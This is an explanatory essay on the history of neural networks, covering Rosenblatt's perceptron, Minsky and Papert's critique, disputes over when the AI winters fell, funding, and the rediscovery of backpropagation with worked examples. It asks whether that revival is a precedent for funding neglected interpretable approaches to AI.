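# The revival of neural networks as a precedent for neglected approaches to AI

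## Neural networks, AI winters and the argument from precedent

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, which learns the strengths of its connections from examples. Today's chatbots and image recognisers are neural networks, but for long periods in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), most researchers regarded the idea as a dead end. They dropped it around 1970, came back to it in the 1980s, lost interest in the 1990s and took it up again after 2012, when it became the dominant approach. Some people argue from this history that other neglected approaches may have as much potential, including ways of building AI systems that people can read and check. The strength of this argument depends on what held neural networks back, which could have been a lack of money, computing power or data, a missing idea, or the limits of the networks themselves.

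### Learned weights and written rules

A single unit in a neural network receives signals from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit has two inputs, A and B, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2. It switches on only when A and B are both on. If both weights are raised to 2 and the threshold stays the same, either input is enough to switch it on. Changing the weights therefore changes what the unit computes, even with the same wiring, and training is a search for weights that make it compute the right thing.

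Useful networks arrange many units in layers. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reprints a 1989 article by Naomi Freundlich about one such network, NetTalk, which learned to pronounce English text. NetTalk had 300 units and over 10,000 connections. Its input layer took in letters and its output layer had units for the 55 speech sounds of English, with a hidden layer between them. The weights started at random, so the first output was babble. Given the N in "can", for example, the network produced "ah". The training procedure compared that sound with the correct one, calculated the error and weakened the connections that had led to it. Backpropagation is the method for calculating how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to the error. After training on 1,000 words, NetTalk could also pronounce words it had not been trained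 on. Its output soon reflected the difference between vowels and consonants, although nobody had programmed that in.

In symbolic AI, people write down what the program should know as explicit symbols and rules, and the program applies them. Its best-known products were the expert systems of the 1980s, which encoded specialists' knowledge. The first version of one such system, XCON, used 480 rules to turn a customer's order for a DEC computer into a configuration the factory could build. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how expert systems were built. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the experts, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer followed the chain of rules back to the faulty one and asked the expert what to change.

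NetTalk has no such chain to follow, only thousands of numbers, none of which represents a rule that anyone wrote. Researchers call a model interpretable by design if people can follow how it reaches an output without needing someone to explain it afterwards. Expert systems came close to that ideal, unlike neural networks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, people long saw the two approaches as mutually exclusive, and competition for funding bred animosity between the two camps.

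### What counts as an AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest in AI, or in one approach to it, fall sharply. The phrase was in use by 1984, in the middle of a boom, for something that had not yet happened. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the big government programmes collapse, every startup fails, funding disappears and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this unlikely. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion.

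Writers on the history of AI later applied the label to earlier years as well, and they disagree on the dates. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the usual dates, with a first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 and a second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The modern introduction to Freundlich's article describes one long winter that began with a critical book in 1969 and lasted into the 1990s, with a short revival in between. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) reviews sixteen published illustrations of AI's history and concludes that the history is many overlapping cycles of hype, not a single wave. None of the sixteen shows the boom in Semantic Web research, an effort to make web pages readable by machines, and most mark those years as winter. The dates given for a winter therefore depend a good deal on which part of AI the historian is looking at.

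Whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s is disputed. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, recounts the familiar story, in which funders punished AI researchers for failing to deliver what they had promised. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded AI research at unprecedented levels for a decade, then began to cut funding when the promised machines failed to appear. The roboticist Hans Moravec remembered contracts of two million dollars a year shrinking to almost nothing. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill argued against funding much of the field. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) notes that two participants, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, both referred to a "winter" in the 1970s.

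The history of funding is less clear than these memories suggest. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that ARPA's AI funding for its three main university centres, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, "did not cease or even diminish much" after a change of management in 1969, but the agency demanded more interim reports and tangible results. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition alone. Robotics lost funding later in the decade, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. The Council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews and made little use of the agencies' own records, so its finding is not conclusive either.

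Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, where he argues that AI as a whole grew steadily through the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what are supposed to have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print, judging by Google's database of scanned books.

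The history of AI teaching supports the same conclusion. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. The ACM's 1968 model curriculum offered AI as one advanced elective. By 1991, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for all students.

Haigh argues that the memory of a winter lasted because any cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members went on to give the keynotes and write the memoirs. That seems right, but his figures count people, and a winter is partly about money. Membership can triple while grants per researcher fall. Haigh calls the data a first step, but they do rule out a mass departure from AI in the 1970s.

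The evidence for the bust of the late 1980s is much stronger. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Companies that had bought expert systems found that they needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this for its own systems. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. Haigh therefore describes a two-decade slump, far longer than Senator's second winter. Even this slump was uneven, since US federal funding for AI research was still rising in 1988, when it reached $274 million, up from $106 million in 1984, according to the National Research Council. Universities kept their AI courses and established professors,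 and in South Korea both funding and publications grew.

### A different calendar for neural networks

None of these dates fits neural networks, which fared worst during some of AI's best years. In the 1970s, while SIGART tripled in size, neural networks were almost absent from the field. The trigger was the 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of the perceptron, an early network that learns only one layer of weights. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted of its time, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, which said that there had been many attempts to build learning programs from random networks but "none of them have met with any degree of success". So the growth that Haigh documents was growth in symbolic AI, and the increasing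 number of students who took AI courses learned a version of the subject that left out neural networks.

Some of the work continued outside AI departments. Haigh stresses that many researchers in engineering schools thought of their field as pattern recognition or machine learning and had never belonged to AI. A count of neural network research limited to AI departments will miss their work.

In the late 1980s the positions reversed. As the market for expert systems failed, Freundlich reported 2,000 participants at a neural network meeting in San Diego and more than 100 companies working on the technology. A DARPA study had just recommended spending $400 million on it over eight years. In The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, Papert himself concedes that neural networks have replaced AI as the favourite child of computer science. The $400 million was only a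 recommendation, though, and The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* announced a two-year programme of seed grants, partly to find out whether a long-term investment would be wise.

According to IEEE Spectrum, both symbolic AI and neural networks had fallen out of academic fashion by the 1990s. Haigh describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s, despite a flurry of interest around 1995. But *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) finds that two specialist journals, *Network* and *Neural Network World*, published AI research steadily through the supposed second winter.

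The main dates, mostly from Haigh's columns, run as follows:

- **1958:** The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron.
- **1969:** Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*, on the limits of one-layer networks.
- **1973:** Lighthill's report criticises AI research in Britain.
- **1982:** A paper by the physicist John Hopfield revives interest in neural networks.
- **1986:** David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish their paper on backpropagation in *Nature*; attendance at AI conferences peaks.
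- **1987:** DARPA abandons its self-driving land vehicle as the AI boom fades; neural network researchers start a conference of their own.
- **1996:** A neural network from Bell Labs goes into commercial machines that read cheques.
- **2012:** AlexNet, a neural network, wins the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin.

### The argument from precedent

A neglected approach is one that receives far less money and attention than its rivals, whatever the reason. With that definition the argument runs:

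1. For decades, funders gave neural networks too little support.
2. Neural networks had large potential all along.
3. The lack of support helped to hide that potential.
4. Today's interpretable approaches suffer a similar neglect.
5. So they may hide comparable potential.

A yearly record of spending by approach would test premise 1 directly, but the National Research Council's tables give federal totals for AI without separating out neural networks. Publications are a rough substitute. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) sorts papers into a neural and a symbolic group by search terms such as "perceptron" and "expert system", then tracks how often other researchers cited each group. However, citations measure attention, not money. The premise also needs to specify which decades it covers. The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, and there was plenty of interest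 around 1988, so the lean periods are roughly the 1970s to the early 1980s and the mid-1990s to about 2010.

**Potential.** Premise 2 has proved true, at least of today's networks. By Senator's count, one paper at the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had large language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) in its title, and 264 did at the 2025 conference. It is less clear that the networks people abandoned had this potential. Rosenblatt's machine had 512 adjustable weights in a single layer, whereas AlexNet had 650,000 units in many layers and relied on training methods that nobody had in 1969.

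Premise 3, on cause, is the hardest to test because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. It depends on the binding constraint, the one shortage whose removal would have let the approach advance. Freundlich credited the revival of the 1980s to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules, and IEEE Spectrum adds that before the Web there was too little digital data to train on. Grants to neural network researchers in 1975 could hardly have produced the Web or a modern chip, but they might have led to a better learning rule sooner, since finding one takes only a few people with time to think. The useful evidence is therefore which shortage ended just before each advance, and whether researchers with funding got further than those without it.

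**Similarity.** Premise 4 needs figures for the share of money and papers that interpretable approaches get today, and a reason for the neglect. Researchers may ignore an approach because nobody has tried it properly, or because they tried it and it did worse. It can be hard to tell which is true. Rich, for example, believed in 1983 that neural networks had already been properly tried. Comparing approaches with equal data and computing power would help, especially if the results show whether the gap in performance narrows as both grow.

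The single case of neural networks is enough to show that a neglected approach *can* have large potential. Funders also need to know how often this happens, which means counting the failures too. Artificial life, a fashionable attempt in the 1990s to study evolution inside computers, faded as a discipline, and no one cites it as a precedent. In 1999 the National Research Council drew a more cautious lesson from speech recognition, where statistical methods from outside mainstream AI had beaten the favoured ones. The Council reasoned that nobody could have predicted that result, so funders should support competing approaches, including unfashionable ones. This argument doesn't depend on any particular neglected approach succeeding as neural networks did.

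## The perceptron and its abandonment, 1957 to 1971

Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron in a 1957 report for the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and within about three years his team there had built one, the Mark I. By the time he died in 1971, almost everyone else building such machines had given up. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, traced how this happened, partly through interviews with the researchers and the officials who had funded their work.

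### The Mark I and its learning rule

The Mark I filled a room. Its input was a 20-by-20 grid of photocells, called sensory units. These fed 512 association units, each of which took signals from up to 40 photocells through connections of fixed strength. The association units fed eight response units, whose on-off pattern was the machine's output. Only the weights leading to the response units could change, so the Mark I counts as a one-layer network despite its three sets of units. Small motors set these 512 weights by turning variable resistors.

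Rosenblatt's team wired the grid to the association units at random, an idea Rosenblatt took from brain research. Karl Lashley had found that damage to an animal's memory sometimes depended more on how much brain tissue he removed than on where he removed it, and concluded that a memory is spread over a whole region. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who was building rival machines, thought the random layer served no purpose and broke up any structure in the picture. He told Olazaran that he once took his suitcase-sized machine to Rosenblatt's laboratory and solved a small problem on it, and that Rosenblatt's group then had "a hell of a time" with the same problem on the Mark I.

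To train a perceptron, someone shows it a picture and compares each response unit's output with the correct one. If the output is right, nothing changes. If the unit stayed off when it should have switched on, the learning rule adds a fixed amount to the weight of every connection that was carrying a signal. If the unit switched on when it should have stayed off, the rule subtracts the same amount. In symbols, the change in a weight is

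Δw = η (t − o) v

where η is the step size, t the correct output, o the actual output and v the signal on that connection, with t, o and v all either 0 or 1.

Suppose a response unit has a threshold of 0.5 and three incoming weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. A picture that should switch the response unit on activates the first and third association units, but the total is only 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the response unit stays off. A correction with a step size of 0.2 raises the first weight to 0.4 and the third to 0.3, while the second stays at 0.5 because its association unit was off. The same picture now gives a total of 0.7, and the response unit switches on.

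A correction for one picture can spoil the answer to another, so the trainer has to go through the whole set many times. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 states that if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every picture, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Marvin Minsky said later that he did not believe this at first, and that he had "a tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem does not establish how long training will take or whether a suitable setting exists.

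Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published a second learning rule in the same year. Their rule measures the error before the unit compares its total with the threshold, so larger errors lead to larger corrections. Backpropagation later developed from this rule.

### Promises in 1958, problems in 1962

The Office of Naval Research, which funded research for the US Navy, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. Rosenblatt simulated it on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM computer. The program was shown squares placed at random on the left or right of a field, and it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. According to the New York Times, the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told the paper that later perceptrons would recognise people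 and call out their names, and that after one more difficult step they would translate speech instantly. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the headline from 13 July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Marshall Yovits, who was in charge of the project's funding at ONR, told Olazaran that the agency welcomed the publicity because it needed to keep public support. Some of the hype also came from Rosenblatt himself, who wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas. He was much more careful in a 1960 answer reprinted in *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems and documents about him. He said that his group wanted to find out how far it was feasible to duplicate human learning, and that he could not yet say whether a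 better way of learning existed.

Rosenblatt's 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, acknowledges the machine's limits. A perceptron classed two pictures as alike if they covered mostly the same points of the grid. It could learn to tell a triangle from a square if the shapes always appeared in about the same place, but a square on the left and a square on the right had no points in common, so it had no basis for putting them in the same class. In the 1958 demonstration the program only had to tell where the square was, and overlap is enough for that. Rosenblatt also wrote that the machine took too long to learn, depended too heavily on a teacher and needed a separate set of association units for every complete scene it might be shown.

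Rosenblatt ended with a list of fifteen open problems. He called two of them "the most baffling impediments" to progress: separating a figure from its background, and recognising abstract relations, such as one object being inside another. He described the first twelve as "mopping-up" operations, in areas where some success was already known to be possible. One of those twelve was finding an efficient way to train the connections that came before the last layer. He badly underestimated this problem, which would stop his field for two decades.

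### What Minsky and Papert proved

The simplest task that defeats a one-layer network is exclusive-or, in which a unit with two inputs must switch on when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold θ. The unit switches on if its total is at least θ, so the task sets four conditions:

- Both inputs off, output off: 0 < θ
- First input on, output on: a ≥ θ
- Second input on, output on: b ≥ θ
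- Both inputs on, output off: a + b < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b ≥ 2θ. By the first condition θ is positive, so 2θ is larger than θ, and a + b must be larger than θ too. But the fourth condition requires a + b to be smaller than θ. No choice of weights and threshold can meet all four conditions, so training cannot find one.

A hidden layer with a single unit removes the difficulty. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5.

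| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | off | 1 | on |
| 0, 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

None of this was new in 1969. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain the limits of one-layer networks in a 1961 review for radio engineers. He added that several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody knew how to train the layers in between.

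A full perceptron can easily compute exclusive-or on two points, because an association unit wired to both points can do the job of the hidden unit. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert asked the harder question of how many points of the picture a single association unit must be connected to for the whole machine to succeed at a given task. They called this number the order of the perceptron. The design was attractive because it combined many small, local observations in parallel, and it loses that advantage if one unit must be connected to the entire picture.

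Minsky and Papert's starkest result concerns parity, the task of determining whether the number of active points is odd or even. With two points, this is exclusive-or. They proved that a perceptron computing parity must have at least one association unit connected to every point on the grid, however large the grid is. On the Mark I, that would have meant 400 connections to a single unit, ten times the maximum the machine allowed.

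The other famous result concerns connectedness, the task of saying whether a figure is all in one piece. Here too the required order grows with the size of the grid, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points some units would have to look at many hundreds of them. For units that see only a small patch each, there is a short proof. Take a long figure in two pieces. Redrawing its left end joins the pieces, and so does redrawing its right end, but redrawing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. If the figure is long enough, no unit sees both ends. Let L be the contribution to the response unit's total from the units that see the left end, R the contribution from those that see the right end, and M the contribution from all the others. Redrawing an end changes L to L′ or R to R′ and leaves M as it was. A correct machine would need:

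- Original figure, two pieces: L + R + M < θ
- Left end redrawn, one piece: L′ + R + M ≥ θ
- Right end redrawn, one piece: L + R′ + M ≥ θ
- Both ends redrawn, two pieces: L′ + R′ + M < θ

The first and last lines add up to less than 2θ, but the middle two contain the same terms and add up to at least 2θ. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, on a larger scale.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program handles both tasks easily. To test connectedness, a program can start at any black square, mark it and its black neighbours, repeat this for each newly marked square until it finds no more, and then check whether any black squares remain unmarked. This comparison favoured symbolic AI, the approach both of them worked in.

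H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, answered Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review of *Perceptrons*. He wrote that people cannot see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots, and the book's cover showed two tangled patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, and such a model can reasonably fail where people do. This is a good answer on parity but a weaker one on connectedness, because people separate objects from their backgrounds all the time, and Rosenblatt had listed that task as one of his two worst problems.

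### The judgement about deeper networks

All these theorems are about perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. *Perceptrons* has only a few sentences on networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert saw "no reason to suppose" that the virtues of the simple machine would carry over to them. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful convergence theorem for networks with many layers.

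So Minsky and Papert said openly that this was a guess. Block objected that they had taken the simple perceptron for the final structure, whereas enthusiasts had studied it first and treated it as "a temporary handhold". He thought the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored" and listed work on networks with more layers and with feedback. Widrow likewise complained to Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it did nothing, while his own group had already moved on to more complicated networks.

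Block was right about the potential of deeper perceptrons, but in 1970 he had no more evidence than Minsky and Papert did. He wrote that these machines might turn out to be rich in behaviour "once the mathematical tools become available", and nobody could say when that would be. A funder reading both sides would have found solid theorems about simple perceptrons, which few people wanted to defend, but only opposing hunches about the deeper ones that mattered.

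### Whether the book ended the research

Two of the three groups that led American neural network research in the early 1960s, Widrow's at Stanford and one at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had left the field by about 1966. *Perceptrons* did not appear until 1969, which contradicts the popular story that the field was thriving until the book killed it.

Widrow's group never found a general rule for training a network with two learning layers. Its main machine, the Madaline, contained several simple learning units whose outputs went to a vote. Suppose five units vote, the correct answer is yes, and three of them output no. The trainer then corrects one of the three, choosing the one whose output takes the smallest adjustment to flip. The method works because the voting rule is fixed, so it is clear which change in the first layer will correct the answer. If the second layer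 also learns, an error might lie in either layer, and there are no correct outputs specified for the hidden units. In 1962 Widrow reported a procedure that changed the first layer if possible and the second only if necessary. It worked in experiments with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but it was not guaranteed to work. Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that he stopped working on neural networks for lack of success.

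The SRI group started its work after Rosenblatt visited uninvited around 1959, looking for engineers who could make smaller adjustable weights than his motor-driven ones. With Army money from 1960, Charles Rosen and his colleagues built Minos, the largest neural network machine of the period, with 6,600 weights stored in magnetic cores. Its results were modest. In one test the group trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols, and after 75 passes through the set it still made about five errors per pass on those same slides. The test ended when the projector broke. Nils Nilsson of SRI wrote in a 1965 book that no efficient procedure existed for training both layers of such a machine, and Rosen told Olazaran that "everybody was aware of that problem."

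The Army contract ran out at the start of 1966. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. It then built a mobile robot, Shakey, with money from ARPA.

The evidence that these groups lacked a way to train hidden layers is strong, because Hawkins in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 and Nilsson in 1965 all described the problem in print. The interviews are weaker evidence. They date from about 1989, when backpropagation had made the training of hidden layers famous, and people may have remembered the problem as more decisive than it felt at the time. It is less certain whether the groups would have continued this work with more money, since at SRI the ideas and the funding ran out at the same time.

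Minsky's influence also began well before *Perceptrons*. He criticised perceptrons in a widely read 1961 paper and argued with Rosenblatt at conferences, which people in computing remembered as a "great spectator sport". He and Papert started work on the book around 1963, partly because they thought neural networks were wasting research money. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the main arguments had done damage by the mid-1960s. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

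Olazaran's explanation is social. He argues that scientists can always go on disputing what a result means, and that a controversy ends when one side has gathered enough allies, including funders, institutions and machines. On this view, the winners' superiority is a result of the settlement, so it cannot explain why they won. This accounts well for how theorems about single-layer networks came to discredit multilayer ones, but less well for Widrow, who had plenty of allies and left because he could not get his networks to learn.

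*Perceptrons* probably did the most harm after 1969, by discouraging newcomers. Minsky said in 1981 that the book had stopped papers on perceptrons, and that no other significant one had appeared for ten years. Papert later complained that AI researchers had taken it as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do. David Rumelhart, who later helped revive the field, taught from *Perceptrons* and Minsky's collection on symbolic AI at about the same time, and followed the collection in his own research.

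Once few researchers still worked on neural networks, the lack of competing work became an argument against the approach. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses among the evidence for symbolic AI.

### Who had the money and the computers

Symbolic AI had much richer backers. By one historian's estimate, which Olazaran quotes, ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964 and concentrated it on MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. Rosenblatt depended mainly on ONR. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, remembered ONR having funds "at the level of $40 or 50 K", while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. He said that Rosenblatt sought funding from ARPA and the National Science Foundation without success, well before *Perceptrons* came out.

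Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, gave a different account at a memorial tribute in 1971. He said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until a few years before, when the money "melted like summer snow". O'Brien blamed the Mansfield amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that limited military funding to research with direct military relevance.

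The two recollections are hard to reconcile. Neither man was quoting from financial records, and neither gave a sum for the perceptron alone. O'Brien's figure may include Rosenblatt's other projects, which ranged from transferring memories between rats to detecting planets around other stars. It is unclear from these recollections whether Rosenblatt had plenty of money in the years when he failed to train a deeper network, as O'Brien believed, or only a small fraction of his rivals' funding, as Denicoff did.

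The officials doubted that more money would have helped. Yovits said that a large machine would have been pointless at the time, and Denicoff thought that any research programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress in its first few years. Both were defending their own agency's decisions, but they were also describing a real difficulty. Rosenblatt wanted to build bigger perceptrons, but they would still have had only one trainable layer.

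The gap in computing is easier to document. ARPA's favoured centres had large digital computers early on, whereas the SRI group got its first in June 1964, more than four years into its project. Rosen said that without a computer to simulate a network on, the group had to build "right from scratch all the bits and pieces". For the weights, Rosenblatt's group used motors, Widrow's used electroplated resistors, and SRI tried electroplating before settling on magnetic cores. Much of the money for neural networks therefore went into making weights, which left less for working out how to train the networks.

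### Those who carried on

Rosenblatt never gave up on perceptrons, and in his last years at Cornell he was building one that would see, hear and speak. He named it Tobermory, after the talking cat in a story by Saki, and its hardware filled a large room. O'Brien recalled that if a mouse ran across the floor, Tobermory was meant to combine the sight of its white shape and long tail with the sound of its squeak, and say that it must be a mouse. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday.

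Engineers continued one part of the work under other names. Widrow used his learning rule to make antennas that became less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. At Bell Laboratories, Robert Lucky and his colleagues built filters that adapted to each telephone line, and by Widrow's account these let modems send four times as much data without loss of reliability. Widrow described such a filter as a neural network with one neuron. His group had meanwhile renamed its basic unit from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element" because neural networks were no longer popular.

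Most of the others moved towards psychology and the study of the brain. In the United States, James Anderson worked on networks that store memories as associations, and Stephen Grossberg on networks that learn without a teacher. In Europe, which was relatively stronger than it had been in the 1960s, Teuvo Kohonen also studied associative memory, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections arrange themselves into orderly maps, and Geoffrey Hinton wrote a thesis on vision. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked in Japan. Even James Lighthill's 1973 report, which badly harmed British robotics, treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the three main parts of AI. Rumelhart remembered these researchers as working "pretty much in isolation" and hardly visible to people in AI.

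## Backpropagation and the zip code reader, 1970 to the late 1990s

The groups that gave up on neural networks in the 1960s had no dependable way to train a hidden layer, partly because a perceptron's units are either on or off. Suppose a hidden unit has a total input of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.5. If the trainer lowers one of its weights slightly, the total might fall to 0.97, but the unit stays on and the network's output doesn't change, so the trainer cannot tell whether the change was a good one. A larger change may switch the unit off and flip the output, but the trainer cannot predict this from the effects of smaller changes.

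The solution was to replace the on-off step with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight then makes a small change in the output, whose size the trainer can calculate. Terrence Sejnowski, who helped create NetTalk, told Olazaran that the two curves are very similar but mathematically the difference is "like night to day". Widrow wrote in 1990 that backpropagation never occurred to anyone in the 1960s, largely because they worked almost exclusively with on-off units. That is slightly unfair to Rosenblatt, whose 1962 book contains a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that sent corrections from the response units back towards the photocells. But he had no slopes from which to calculate those corrections, and no theory of how well such a machine would perform.

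### One weight, step by step

Take a network with two inputs, A and B, two hidden units, H1 and H2, and one output unit. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and puts the total x through the sigmoid:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total of 0 gives an output of 0.5. The task is exclusive-or, and both inputs are on, so the correct output is 0. Suppose the weights are currently:

- Into H1: 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B
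- Into H2: 0.3 from A and −0.3 from B
- Into the output unit: 1 from H1 and −0.5 from H2

This example leaves out the threshold that real networks also adjust for each unit. H1 has a total of 1.0 and an output of 0.731. H2 has a total of 0 and an output of 0.5. The output unit's total is therefore 0.731 − 0.25 = 0.481, which the sigmoid turns into 0.618. The output should be 0, so it is 0.618 too high.

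To find out how much the weight from A to H1 contributed, imagine raising it by a tiny amount and follow the effect forwards:

1. Input A is 1, so H1's total rises by the same amount as the weight.
2. The slope of the sigmoid at an output of h is h(1 − h), so H1's output rises by 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 times as much.
3. The connection from H1 to the output unit has a weight of 1, so the output unit's total rises by 1 times that.
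4. The slope at the output unit is 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.236.

Multiplying the four factors gives 1 × 0.197 × 1 × 0.236 = 0.046, so raising the weight by 0.01 would raise the output by about 0.00046. Because the output is too high, the method lowers the weight. It multiplies 0.046 by the error of 0.618 and by a step size, here 1, and subtracts the result, 0.029, which takes the weight from 0.6 to 0.571. The weight from A to H2 rises from 0.3 to 0.318, because a higher value at H2 lowers the output. After one correction to all six weights, the output falls from 0.618 to 0.587. Training repeats this thousands of times over all four combinations of inputs.

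Steps 3 and 4 are the same for every weight leading into H1, so it would be wasteful to repeat them for each one. Backpropagation does the sums in the opposite order. It starts with the error at the output unit and works back, giving each unit a share of the blame, δ:

- Output unit: δ = o(1 − o)(t − o)
- Hidden unit: δ = h(1 − h) × w × (δ of the output unit)
- Change in any weight: Δw = η δ v

Here o is the actual output, t the correct one, h the hidden unit's output, w the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit, η the step size and v the signal on the connection. With several output units, the middle line adds up the error contributions from all of them. The last line is Rosenblatt's learning rule with δ in place of the plain error. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are, whereas testing each weight separately would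 require running the whole network once per weight.

Training with backpropagation is a form of gradient descent, which resembles walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the network's total error. The walk can end in a hollow that is not the lowest point. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guaranteed that the perceptron's learning rule would find a correct setting of the weights if one existed, but backpropagation has no such guarantee.

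### A method discovered several times

Control engineers, who work out how to steer a system towards a target, used similar calculations as early as the 1950s. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa described the general backward calculation in his master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. The thesis was about how rounding errors build up in a computer program, and he did not apply the method to neural networks.

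As a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, Paul Werbos went to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 with smooth units and a way to train them, which he thought overturned the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By his account, Minsky replied that every neural modeller knew neurons were on-off devices, and that the work was not promising. In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron. He remembered a Harvard scientist telling him that it was clear and would work but was not enough for a PhD. The political scientist Karl Deutsch then suggested a political application, so Werbos's 1974 thesis used the method to forecast nationalism.

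Olazaran heard this story from Werbos, who wanted credit for backpropagation. But Minsky brought up the episode unprompted in his own interview. He called the idea trivial, said the method learned too slowly and tended to get stuck, and thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it.

In a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton says that he, Rumelhart and Williams invented the method in 1981 without knowing about Werbos's work, and abandoned it after it did not work well on the first problem they tried. He says he returned to it in 1985 and found that it worked. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France published similar methods that year. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published theirs in *Nature* in 1986. In one of their examples, a network learned the relationships between people in two family trees. Its hidden units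 came to represent each person's generation and branch of the family, although its input included neither.

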